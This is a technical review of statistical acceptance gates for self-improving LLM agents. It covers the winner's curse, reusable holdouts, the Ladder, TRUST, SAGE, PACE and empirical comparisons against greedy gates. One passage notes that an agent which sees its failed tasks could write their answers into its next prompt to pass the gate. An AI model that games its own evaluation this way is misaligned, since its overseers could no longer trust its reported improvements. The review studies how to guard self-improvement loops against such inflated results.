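Choosing the best of several candidates creates a bias even on a fresh test set. The winner's curse is the tendency of a candidate selected for its high measured score to have a lower true score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive its size for a proposer that writes $K$ candidates at a time. They model the measured gain of candidate $j$ over the incumbent as

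$$\hat\Delta_j = \Delta_j + b + \eta_j.$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the true gain of candidate $j$, which varies between candidates with standard deviation $\sigma_\Delta$. The error $b$ is common to all candidates, because they are all compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks. The error $\eta_j$ is specific to candidate $j$ and has standard deviation $\sigma_\eta$. The gains and both kinds of error are independent and normally distributed.

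Now compare each candidate with the average of its group. The common error cancels, so measured gains vary within the group with variance $\sigma^2 = \sigma_\Delta^2 + \sigma_\eta^2$, of which only $\sigma_\Delta^2$ reflects real differences. For bell curves, the best estimate of a candidate's true advantage over the group is therefore its measured advantage multiplied by the reliability

$$h = \frac{\sigma_\Delta^2}{\sigma_\Delta^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}.$$

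This also holds for the winner, since the measured scores alone determine which candidate wins. The highest of $K$ independent draws from a bell curve lies on average $\kappa_K$ standard deviations above the mean, where $\kappa_4 \approx 1.03$ and $\kappa_{16} \approx 1.77$. So the winner's expected measured advantage is $\sigma\kappa_K$, its expected true advantage is $h\sigma\kappa_K$, and the measurement overstates it by

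$$(1-h)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

On a fresh set $b$ averages zero, so the winner's measured gain over the incumbent is too high by the same amount.

Suppose the candidates' true gains have a standard deviation of three points and the error in measuring each candidate has a standard deviation of four. The error figure is about right for 64 tasks if any two candidates disagree on a fifth of them. Then $\sigma$ is 5 and $h$ is 0.36. On average, the best-scoring of four candidates will appear 5.1 points better than the group average but really be 1.9 points better. If the average candidate is two points worse than the incumbent, the winner will on average appear about three points better than the incumbent but really be very slightly worse.

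With 16 candidates, the winner's measured advantage rises to 8.8 points and its true advantage to 3.2. Generating more candidates helps, but the measured advantage grows faster than the true one. Using 16 times as many tasks works better because it reduces the error in each candidate's score to one point. The best of four candidates then scores 3.3 points above average, and its true advantage is 2.9 points.

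A greedy gate adds another bias because it accepts the winner only if the measured gain is positive. If a single candidate is four points worse than the incumbent and the measurement has a standard error of four points, the gate accepts the candidate 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain overstates the true gain by an average of 6.1 points.

For a single decision, the remedy is to choose the winner on some tasks and test it on others, as the policy-improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues did. When many rounds use the same set of tasks, Hu and Tang's formula no longer applies. Any luck in the incumbent's score makes it harder for every later candidate to win, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. This may block some bad changes, but it may also protect an incumbent that won partly by luck.

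### Fresh tasks or fewer answers

Drawing fresh tasks for every test avoids the problem of reuse but requires many more tasks. If the proposer had written 1,000 candidates in advance, a single set of about 2,120 tasks would give 95% confidence that every estimated score is within five percentage points of the true score. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, and the number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But if each candidate depends on earlier results and needs its own set of that size, the total is about 2.1 million tasks.

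The gate can avoid most of this problem by revealing very little. Dwork and colleagues analyse a procedure called SparseValidate, which returns one bit for each question about the held-out set and stops after $B$ positive answers. A gate that tells the proposer only "accepted" or "rejected" works this way.

Suppose such a gate tests up to 100 candidates and retires the task set after five acceptances. There are about 79 million possible sequences of verdicts. Once the proposer's random choices are fixed, each sequence determines the next candidate, so the proposer could have listed all the possible candidates in advance. By the union bound, reuse multiplies the chance of a false acceptance by at most 79 million. For $k$ tests and a limit of $B$ acceptances, the factor is at most $k^B$.

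The error rate falls exponentially as tasks are added. If the gate requires a measured lead of ten points, then by Hoeffding's inequality one reused set of about 5,160 tasks is enough to keep the total risk over all 100 tests at 5%. With fresh tasks, each test would need about 1,520, or 152,000 altogether. The smaller total is enough only if the proposer learns nothing about the gate's tasks except the verdicts.

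### The reusable holdout

A proposer may need more than verdicts. Dwork and colleagues' other algorithm, Thresholdout, gives numerical answers. It has a training set, which the proposer may study freely, and a held-out set, which only the algorithm can read. For each candidate it does the following:

1. Calculate the candidate's average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, report the training average.
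3. Otherwise, report the held-out average with random noise added, and deduct one from a budget of $B$ such corrections.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The noise makes the answers nearly independent of any single held-out task, a property known as differential privacy. A proposer can therefore learn about the population from the answers but very little about the particular sample. To keep every answer within $\tau$ of the true score over $k$ queries, except with probability $\delta$, Thresholdout needs a held-out set of size

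$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\!\big(\ln(k/\delta)/\tau\big)}\right\}.$$

The number of tasks needed again grows with the logarithm of the number of queries. It also grows with the number of times the proposer overfits its training set, since only overfitting uses up the budget.

The constants hidden in this formula are very large. For 1,000 queries, ten corrections and an error of five points, the explicit version of the bound requires about 69 million tasks, over 30 times as many as fresh test sets would need. Reuse requires fewer tasks only in much longer runs. At a million queries, the bound is about 112 million tasks, compared with 3.5 billion for fresh sets. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these constants for practical use. In their experiment with random labels, a version with much less noise prevented the false 63% score using 10,000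 held-out examples, though without the formal guarantee.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a simpler rule for leaderboards. The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is five points, the best score can improve at most about 20 times, however many submissions there are. This limits the number of possible histories, and the same counting argument as for verdicts limits the error. With a suitable margin, the reported best score differs from the true best by at most

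$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

with high probability. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

With 4,000 test questions, going from 1,000 submissions to a million multiplies the Ladder's bound by about 1.13, compared with 32 for a leaderboard that reveals every score. The Ladder achieves this by withholding accurate scores from candidates that fail to improve on the best so far, which is acceptable for a gate that would discard them anyway.

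Choosing the margin is awkward, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets it to one standard error of the paired difference. This corresponds to a significance level of roughly 15%. They call it mainly heuristic, because the usual theory of the test no longer holds once submissions depend on earlier results.

The guarantee also depends on who shares test results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that a contestant with $M$ accounts raises the number of samples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ to the order of $M/\epsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A self-improving system is in the same position if it runs several branches against one test set and lets them exchange results.

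### Raising the bar for reused tasks

TRUST, the gate that limits the false evolution rate, returns its validation tasks to a common pool after each round. To compensate, Gao and colleagues require stronger results when reuse is likely. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that the next task has already appeared in an earlier test, and let $\beta$ be an allowance for the bias this causes. With tolerance $\varepsilon$, the correction moves the boundary of TRUST's non-inferiority test from a score difference of $-\varepsilon$ to

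$$-\varepsilon + 2\zeta\beta.$$

The main experiments use $\beta = 0.01$. When every available task is reused, the evidence must therefore show that the candidate's loss is below eight points rather than the usual ten.

The limit on the false evolution rate then holds for any number of rounds and does not grow with reuse, because the proof assumes that reuse never inflates an unacceptable candidate's expected result by more than the allowance $\beta$. But the random-answer attack shows that this bias can keep growing with the number of queries, so a fixed $\beta$ may be large enough early in a run and too small later.

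Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they give no way to estimate $\beta$ from data. In one of their settings, the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement fell from 23% without the correction to zero at $\beta = 0.03$, but the final gain was highest at $\beta = 0.01$. Tuning $\beta$ this way requires a separate test set that the loop has never used, and a developer with plenty of unused tasks has less need to reuse the old ones.

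### Limiting what the system can become

A different approach limits which models the system can reach. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. A family with a high VC dimension can fit almost any data, including noise.

Their Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it passes both of these checks:

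- The new model belongs to a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most $d$.
- Its error on $n$ validation examples is lower than the old model's by at least $2\epsilon_V + \tau$.

The quantity $\epsilon_V$ is large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta_V$, the validation error is within $\epsilon_V$ of the true error for every model in the family at once. It is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta_V)}{n}}.$$

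The theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta_V-\delta$, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, and the final model's error exceeds that of the best model in the family by at most about $\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. The first part holds because the new model's true error is at most its validation error plus $\epsilon_V$, the old model's is at least its validation error minus $\epsilon_V$, and the required margin covers both deviations.

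The number of changes does not appear, because $\epsilon_V$ already covers every model the system could adopt. For the same reason, the first conclusion holds even if the proposer has read the validation examples. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging population, that the training and validation sets are independent, and that the learner picks the model with the lowest training error in whatever class it is using. The developer must also fix the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation data.

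Wang and colleagues also prove that a guarantee covering every possible data distribution continues to hold after self-modification only if the VC dimension of the reachable models stays bounded. A system without such a bound may still work, since large neural networks often generalize well where this theory gives no guarantee. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk accumulates over hundreds of modifications. In one of their experiments, a policy that kept adding capacity ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for the Two-Gate policy.

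Whether the rule is usable depends on the size of the cap. The VC dimension of a network with a billion adjustable parameters can be in the tens of billions, so an $\epsilon_V$ of five points would require trillions of validation examples. Far fewer are needed for an agent that changes only a prompt of 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000. The union bound over all possible prompts gives an $\epsilon_V$ of five points with about 217,000 tasks, but the gate would still reject any change with a measured gain below ten points.

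The table compares how the required number of tasks grows with the number of candidates $k$ for an error of $\epsilon$, leaving out constants and slower-growing factors. $B$ is the allowed number of acceptances or corrections.

| Method | What the proposer may see | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks for every test | Everything, after each test | $k \log k/\epsilon^2$ |
| One set, all scores released | Every score | At least $k/\epsilon^2$ |
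| One set, verdicts only | Accepted or rejected | $B \log k/\epsilon^2$ |
| Thresholdout | Training scores and $B$ noisy corrections | $\sqrt{B}\log k/\epsilon^2$ |
| The Ladder | Clear new best scores | $\log k/\epsilon^3$ |
| Two-Gate rule | Everything | $d/\epsilon^2$ |

In the worst case, then, reusing one set and releasing every score saves almost nothing compared with collecting fresh tasks each time.

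### Why reuse did little damage in image recognition

Machine-learning researchers reused test sets in this way for years, with better results than the theory suggested. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then retested models from the whole period.

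Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 lower for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Overfitting to the old test sets does not appear to be the main cause, because it should have hurt later models most, as researchers had tuned them on those sets for longer. Later models instead lost less accuracy. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

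Competitions gave similar results. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues examined many Kaggle contests and, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The 2025 paper itself studies automated searches for good training settings. It found no harm from overfitting to the validation score in about 60% of runs, and some harm in the rest.

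The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests two partial explanations. Competing models tend to make similar predictions, so testing a thousand of them is less likely to produce a misleadingly good score than testing a thousand unrelated guesses. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements over the previous best, so they unintentionally follow something like the Ladder.

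### Agents that read their own failures

The image-recognition record is only partly reassuring for a self-improving agent. The agent's candidates are probably similar to one another, as the image models were, because successive versions are edits of one program or prompt. In Hu and Tang's experiments, rewrites of the same instruction resembled one another more than they resembled the incumbent. But image-recognition researchers tended to build only on clear improvements, while a greedy gate accepts any lead, however small.

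The ImageNet rankings were also most stable where the differences in accuracy were large. The model that ranked first on the old test set, with 82.9%, ranked third on the new one, and the model that had ranked fourth, with 82.5%, ranked first. Many of the differences a gate has to judge are this small, and the test often has a few hundred tasks or fewer instead of thousands of images.

The biggest difference is that a Kaggle contestant sees a score, whereas many agents see the tasks they failed, their own output and the correct answers. An agent could write those answers into its next prompt, or add a rule that happens to fit four particular failures. The counting arguments behind SparseValidate and the Ladder then no longer apply, because the proposer has learned far more than a few verdicts. A guarantee then requires fresh tasks or a limit on which models the proposer can reach.

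A developer can give the proposer failures from one pool of tasks and run the gate on another. This removes the direct leak but not the effect of repeated selection. Hu and Tang separated the pools in their main study, but the greedy loops' final scores were still 13 to 20 points too high with 16 reused selection tasks.

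## How have acceptance rules performed in self-improving agents?

Most working self-improving agents use a greedy gate or something close to it. Several studies comparing greedy gates with statistical tests largely agree that the tests prevent false acceptances, but disagree about whether the resulting agents are better.

### How working systems accept changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a very loose acceptance rule, since its archive keeps every working agent whatever its score. Hu and Tang note that the system tests agents on progressively larger sets of tasks, which avoids spending much computation on weak ones. A lucky score does less lasting damage than in a system that keeps only one agent, because older agents remain available as starting points. But someone must eventually pick one agent to use, and the highest scorer in a large archive is likely to have been lucky. Besides its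 gains on SWE-bench, the system raised its score on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a stricter rule. A fixed language model studies its failures on one group of tasks and proposes edits to its own harness. The system then tests each edited harness on that group and on a second group, whose tasks the model doesn't see when proposing edits. It attempts each task twice and accepts the edit if the total number of passes falls in neither group and rises in at least one.

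*Masked Erosion* examines a simplified version of this rule, with one attempt per task. Suppose the candidate is identical to the incumbent, and let $\pi$ be the probability of a tie on either group. Each group shows no loss with probability $(1+\pi)/2$. Both groups must show no loss, and they must not both tie, so the gate accepts with probability

$$\left(\frac{1+\pi}{2}\right)^2 - \pi^2 = \frac{1 + 2\pi - 3\pi^2}{4}.$$

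*Masked Erosion* (2026) reports that a gate that splits the tasks accepts a candidate identical to the current agent at most one third of the time, whereas a greedy gate does so almost half the time when ties are rare. Splitting the tasks therefore helps, but many useless changes still pass. Self-Harness also merges all the edits that pass in one round without first testing them together. COMPOSER, the 1992 planning program, avoided this problem by remeasuring the remaining candidates each time it adopted one.

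Zhang and colleagues tested Self-Harness with three models on three benchmarks, and the final harness scored higher on both groups of tasks in all nine combinations. But the gate uses the second group in every decision, so that group is not an independent check. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the second group apparently had only 21 tasks, judging by the reported percentages. One model's score on them rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, and selection could explain much of that gain. Selection could hardly explain the largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0% on 180 tasks that involve using several applications.

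*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a Weco AI system that improves a research agent that writes code for machine-learning and optimization tasks. Each candidate agent works on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget and sees only public scores. The gate grades the candidate's solutions on private data, averages the grades over tasks and repeated runs, and keeps the candidate if its average beats the best so far. This is a greedy gate with a better-protected measure, but the protection is incomplete because the agent that writes new candidates sees the private grades of all earlier ones and can learn from them, as contestants learn from a leaderboard.

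In an eight-day run, the gate accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. The number of acceptances is not good evidence of progress, because if 100 equally good agents were graded in turn and their grades differed only by chance, about four on average would beat all the agents before them.

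Results on four benchmarks not used for selection are better evidence. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four. But the agent accepted at step 47 did better than the final agent on two of them, so it is unclear whether the last two accepted rewrites improved the agent in general.

This run was also only partly recursive, because the human-engineered agent wrote all the rewrites. When Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to one of the improved agents, it too produced rewrites that the gate accepted. They could not tell whether it was better at the job than the original, because of noise and the cost of more runs.

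These three projects show that loops with loose gates can make progress. None of them compared its gate with a statistical test, so they don't show whether a stricter gate would have helped.

### PACE against the greedy gate

ZayxShawn kept the rest of the loop simple to isolate the effect of the gate. A small Qwen2.5 language model solves school math problems, and another model proposes one edit to its instructions in each round. The gate uses the same 40 problems in every round. Another 120 problems, which the gate never uses, measure whether each accepted edit helped.

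In the first experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so the proposer could produce one large improvement by removing it. Over five runs with each of two models, the greedy gate accepted about three edits per run. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 42% of these were false acceptances and 33% were harmful, compared with 30% and 10% for the 3-billion-parameter model. PACE accepted only the real improvement in every run. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

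Five correct acceptances with each model are limited evidence. Even if 45% of a gate's acceptances were false, all five would be correct about 5% of the time. An ordinary paired test of fixed size did as well as PACE, so this experiment supports testing in general rather than the betting method.

The effect on final accuracy was less clear. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose 57 percentage points under both gates. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it rose 74 points under PACE and 54 under the greedy gate, but the greedy gate's results varied so much between runs that ZayxShawn does not treat the gap as established. When the planted instruction was milder, so that removing it would raise accuracy by about 18 points, the gain was 18 points under the greedy gate and 14 under PACE.

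In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers could vary between attempts. Over three runs with each model, the greedy gate accepted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run, 72% to 100% of them falsely. The 0.5-billion-parameter model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, the 1.5-billion model lost an average of 3.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7 between runs, and the 3-billion model lost none. Every statistical gate accepted fewer than one edit per run and left accuracy almost unchanged. ZayxShawn found the same pattern on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions.

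### TRUST and the gates with a lifetime budget

Gao and colleagues ran a broader comparison with more recent models. Their agent could change its own reasoning steps, memory, workflow and choice of methods. They tested it on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two models on each, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They ran each of the six combinations five times, for 30 rounds per run. The gate used 200 validation tasks, and they used 300 test tasks to measure the actual effects of the accepted changes.

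The table averages their results over the six combinations. The third column gives the number of accepted changes that did not raise the test score, and the last column gives the largest fall in test score from any earlier point in a run. Two of the gates use a lifetime risk budget, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does. One uses Hoeffding's inequality and the other uses Bernstein's, which accounts for the variance of the scores.

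| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that did not help | Improving candidates accepted | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 51% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Lifetime budget, Hoeffding | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Lifetime budget, Bernstein | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14% | 0.05 |

TRUST clearly prevents useless acceptances and temporary losses, but its advantage in final score is much less certain. Its average lead over the greedy gate is 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 if the runs are independent. In two of the six combinations, the greedy gate gained more than TRUST, by 4.8 and 1.5 points.

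TRUST accepted only about one in seven of the improving candidates it evaluated, and the greedy gate accepted about half, yet their final results were similar. This can happen if a few large improvements supply most of the gain, because any gate that accepts those will do well even if it rejects many small ones.

The gates with a lifetime budget accepted three changes in 60 runs. The small number of tasks explains much of this. Under the schedule $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ with a 5% budget, the Hoeffding test would require a lead of 19 points in the first round and 28 in the tenth, even if it used all 200 tasks each time. TRUST's test is also easier to pass because it allows losses of up to about ten points, while the other two require evidence of an improvement. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the budget.

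### The Statistical Gödel Machine's own trials

Wu and colleagues first tested their gate on a problem small enough that every true score could be known. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals, and its score is the share of areas it estimates within a set error. It can change only the number of intervals, choosing from seven options. The greedy gate compared the two versions on eight sampled tasks. The statistical gate screened them on the same eight, then ran up to 1,024 more comparisons to confirm any lead.

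In 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, 76.5% of the greedy runs contained at least one false acceptance, and none of the runs with a lifetime budget did. The final score was 75.8% with the greedy gate and 77.7% with the budgeted gate, which used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A gate that tested every candidate at 5%, with no lifetime budget, also made no false acceptances and reached 77.7% with slightly fewer evaluations than the budgeted gate. When the program had to be more accurate, all three gates finished at 61.0% without a false acceptance, but the budgeted gate used about three times as many evaluations as the greedy one.

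The budgeted gate used about 71 task comparisons per round. Wu and colleagues did not try a greedy gate with that many, so some of the improvement may come from more data rather than the test.

In four simulated settings, the lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with any false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Compared with testing each candidate at 5%, it also lowered the final score and raised the cost in all four. At least 98.7% of the reduction came from runs whose only false acceptances had no effect on the true score. The extra caution thus mostly prevented harmless errors, and it also blocked some real improvements.

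The third trial started from the image classifier that Wu and colleagues had retrained at a learning rate of 0.01 and adopted. They trained three more copies from it and selected the one that did best on the development images, where it led by 0.43 points. On 25,000 fresh draws from the confirmation images, this copy won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. On a further set of images, it was 0.04 points better than the incumbent. A greedy gate relying on the development images would have accepted it without visible harm.

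The trial shows that the procedure can adopt one trained model, generate a candidate from it and reject that candidate. Two decisions are far too few to estimate an error rate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a test at the 5% level would also have rejected the second candidate, so the trial gives no evidence for the lifetime budget.

### SAGE's higher final scores

The results most favourable to statistical testing come from SAGE, the gate by Wang and colleagues that counts wins and regressions separately. They compared it with a greedy gate on five benchmarks and four models, using the same proposer and the same number of proposed edits and tokens for both gates. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model. On LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, one model scored 48.78% with SAGE and 34.15% with the greedy gate.

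In 19 of 20 settings, SAGE also reduced the share of already solved tasks that accepted edits broke. The share stayed the same in the other. This is partly by design, since SAGE directly limits that share, and a gate could bring it to zero by rejecting every edit. The final scores are more informative because a gate can't raise them just by rejecting helpful edits.

Tuning may explain some of SAGE's advantage over the greedy gate. SAGE has three adjustable settings: the significance level, the penalty for a regression and the largest share of solved tasks that an edit may break. Wang and colleagues tuned these on data separate from the final test. The greedy gate is SAGE with one fixed combination of settings, so it could not be tuned to the benchmarks. The final test sets may also be small, since the two LiveMath percentages match 14 and 20 correct answers out of 41.

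### Hu and Tang's contrary result

Hu and Tang preregistered the design and hypotheses of a study in which Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions (the TREC benchmark), classifying bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on all three benchmarks and the 7-billion-parameter model on TREC alone, which made four settings. They ran each combination of setting and gate eight times. The model wrote four candidates in each round, and they measured the true results on 600 held-out tasks.

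The greedy loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points too high when they reused 16 selection tasks, and 1 to 5 points too high when they reused 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

Stricter gates did not produce better agents. The preregistered rules included the paired binomial test at 5% and two others:

- Select-then-confirm chooses the best candidate on half of the tasks and accepts it if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
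- The Bayes gate uses earlier pilot runs to estimate how good candidates usually are. It accepts a candidate if its estimated true gain and its measured gain are both positive.

The table gives each rule's final held-out gain minus the greedy gate's, in percentage points with standard errors, using 16 selection tasks.

| Setting | Bayes gate | Select-then-confirm |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | −1.3 ± 3.0 | +2.1 ± 3.6 |
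| Banking77, 1.5 billion | +1.1 ± 0.7 | −1.7 ± 1.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | −2.5 ± 2.4 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | −5.7 ± 1.6 | −0.4 ± 1.6 |
| All four | −2.1 ± 1.1 | −1.6 ± 1.2 |

Neither overall difference is statistically significant, so the study does not prove that the greedy gate is better, but it makes a large general advantage for these two rules unlikely, at least under these conditions. The paired binomial test did worse on TREC, finishing 7.4 points below the greedy gate with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one. With 16 tasks, this test requires at least five wins and no losses, a lead of 31 points, so it rejected many real improvements.

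A larger selection set helped more than a stricter rule. On TREC, increasing the selection set from 16 tasks to 256 raised the greedy loop's true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points with the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 with the larger one. This required 16 times as many evaluations. On GSM8K, no gate gained more than 3.1 points, and the larger set made no clear difference.

Hu and Tang also looked for the loss of accuracy that ZayxShawn had reported when no real improvement was available. Their exploratory runs showed such a loss on Banking77, but the preregistered runs did not. With 16 tasks, the greedy loops' true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, although their measured scores rose by 12.5 points.

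These results conflict less than they seem to. In ZayxShawn's experiments, the loss was clear only for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which Hu and Tang did not use in their study. ZayxShawn's setup also had more randomness in the model's answers. If an agent's answers do not vary between attempts and a greedy gate reuses the same 40 tasks, each acceptance must raise the measured score by at least one task, so 20 acceptances would raise it by at least 50 percentage points. ZayxShawn's greedy gate could accept 20 edits without such a rise because the model's answers varied between attempts. In Hu and Tang's setup, an incumbent with a lucky score was also harder to replace.

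Hu and Tang's preregistered comparison did not include PACE's betting test, so it is not a direct replication of PACE. Its results for the paired binomial test are relevant because that test did as well as PACE in ZayxShawn's experiment with the planted instruction. But the improvement in that experiment was more than 50 points, and the gate had 40 tasks. A test that easily detects such a large gain may still miss the smaller gains available in other settings.

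### SEA on SWE-bench Verified

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) tested a system called SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people have checked for quality. SEA surrounds a fixed language model with up to ten algorithms that guide and modify the agent. One is a statistical gate for harness edits, based on the Statistical Gödel Machine.

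With GPT-5.5 as the base model, the full system solved 34 tasks, compared with 29 for a control that had the same surrounding code but no active algorithms. With GLM 5.2, the figures were 28 and 24. Sengupta had switched off the statistical gate in the full system, so these gains don't measure its effect. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for the rest of the scheduled algorithms combined.

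Sengupta also ran the gate without the other algorithms. The gate accepted no edits, so the agent kept the same configuration as the control. The agent still solved 36 tasks, seven more than the control and two more than the full system. Sengupta rightly attributes these differences to chance.

The accident gives a measure of the noise. Every configuration with GPT-5.5 solved the same 17 tasks and failed the same ten. If each of the other 25 were a coin toss, the difference between two identical runs would have a standard deviation of 3.5 tasks, so an advantage of five tasks in a single run is weak evidence. The full system did better than its comparison run for each of the five base models, which makes some benefit more plausible, but three of those comparisons also included the effect of the surrounding code.

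### Why the studies disagree

*TAME* (2026), which proposes another acceptance rule, compares SAGE's higher scores in all 20 settings with Hu and Tang's finding that tests did not beat greedy acceptance. In the other studies, the results are closer to Hu and Tang's conclusion than the main claims suggest. Greedy acceptance tied with PACE on one model and scored within about one point of TRUST and two points of the Statistical Gödel Machine. The studies mainly disagree about whether preventing false acceptances also produces a better final agent.

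Weak starting points probably explain much of this. ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction, Hu and Tang began with one-sentence prompts, and Self-Harness began with a deliberately minimal harness. One early change can produce most of the available gain when the starting point is this weak. When Hu and Tang repeated their loop with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, the first round produced 90% to 112% of the final improvement. In such cases, the choice of gate has little effect on the final score as long as the gate accepts the early change.

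Later decisions matter more when the agent starts from a good prompt. When Hu and Tang restarted Qwen3.5-4B from a competent instruction, only 5% of its rewrites for TREC were improvements. In the four planned runs with 16 selection tasks, the greedy loops' reported gains averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. A good gate might help more here, but their preregistered comparison of gates used the one-sentence prompts.

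The same problem affects GEPA, a published prompt optimizer. When it started from its own best program and used 16 validation tasks, the reported gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. A large reported improvement on a small, reused test set is therefore poor evidence that a gate works, even when the system is already good.

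The choice of baseline also matters. Wu and colleagues gave their statistical gate far more data than the greedy gate, while Hu and Tang compared rules on the same number of selection tasks. With 16 tasks, a conventional test has so little power that it misses most of the possible gain. With hundreds of tasks, it can detect more real improvements, but the greedy gate also makes fewer serious mistakes. A test's advantage may be greatest between these extremes, or where many useless candidates would otherwise pass.

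The studies also differ in the models they used and the changes they allowed. ZayxShawn and Hu and Tang mainly studied small models that edited their prompts. TRUST and SAGE used newer and generally stronger models, and TRUST's agent could change much more than its prompt. Better proposers might produce more worthwhile improvements, or more plausible changes that do nothing. These studies differ in too many ways to show which effect is larger.

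Small audit sets make the counts of false acceptances uncertain. Suppose an edit is truly two points better and changes the result on 12 of ZayxShawn's 120 audit problems. About a third of the time, the audit would show no improvement, and the edit would be wrongly counted as a false acceptance. Conversely, an edit with no true effect would show an improvement in nearly half of audits and so escape the count. Gao and colleagues' 300 test tasks reduce this problem, and Hu and Tang's 600 reduce it further, but even 600 tasks leave a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points for each candidate.

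The studies also used few runs. ZayxShawn used three to five per setting, Gao and colleagues five, Hu and Tang eight, and Sengupta one. With so few runs, one unusually good or bad early acceptance can change a setting's average.

A developer can avoid the inflated scores without settling the dispute. Hu and Tang recommend testing the first and current versions on tasks that the loop has never used for selection. With 64 such tasks, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as their 16-task loop uses on candidates. This test removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too large to confirm small improvements, which would take a few hundred tasks.

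The comparisons also provide little evidence about very long runs. Hu and Tang's loops lasted 20 rounds, Gao and colleagues' 30 and Wu and colleagues' 40. The argument for a lifetime risk budget is about runs with thousands of changes. Over 20 to 40 rounds, such a budget has little time to show a benefit, but it starts rejecting real improvements almost immediately.

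## Does the cost of evaluation slow recursive self-improvement?

With 200 tasks, a paired test at the 5% level can reliably detect a gain of about six points if the two versions disagree on a tenth of the tasks. Detecting smaller gains takes much larger samples, and some tasks are expensive to run. A self-improving system might therefore use a growing share of its resources to test whether it has improved.

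### Why small gains need large samples

Let $\mu$ be the candidate's true gain and $d$ the share of tasks on which the two versions give different results. Each paired difference is +1, −1 or 0, so its variance is $d-\mu^2$. This is close to $d$ when the gain is small, so the average of $n$ independent differences has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

By the usual normal approximation, a test at the 5% level accepts the candidate if its measured gain exceeds 1.645 standard errors. To pass 80% of the time, the candidate needs a true gain another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. This gives

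$$\mu = 2.487\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n = \frac{6.18\,d}{\mu^2}.$$

The number of tasks needed to detect a gain grows as one over the square of the gain, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. The table shows how many tasks a gate needs at the 5% significance level with 80% power.

| True gain | Paired test, 10% disagreement | Paired test, no losses | Hoeffding test |
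|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,550 | 340 | 45,000 |
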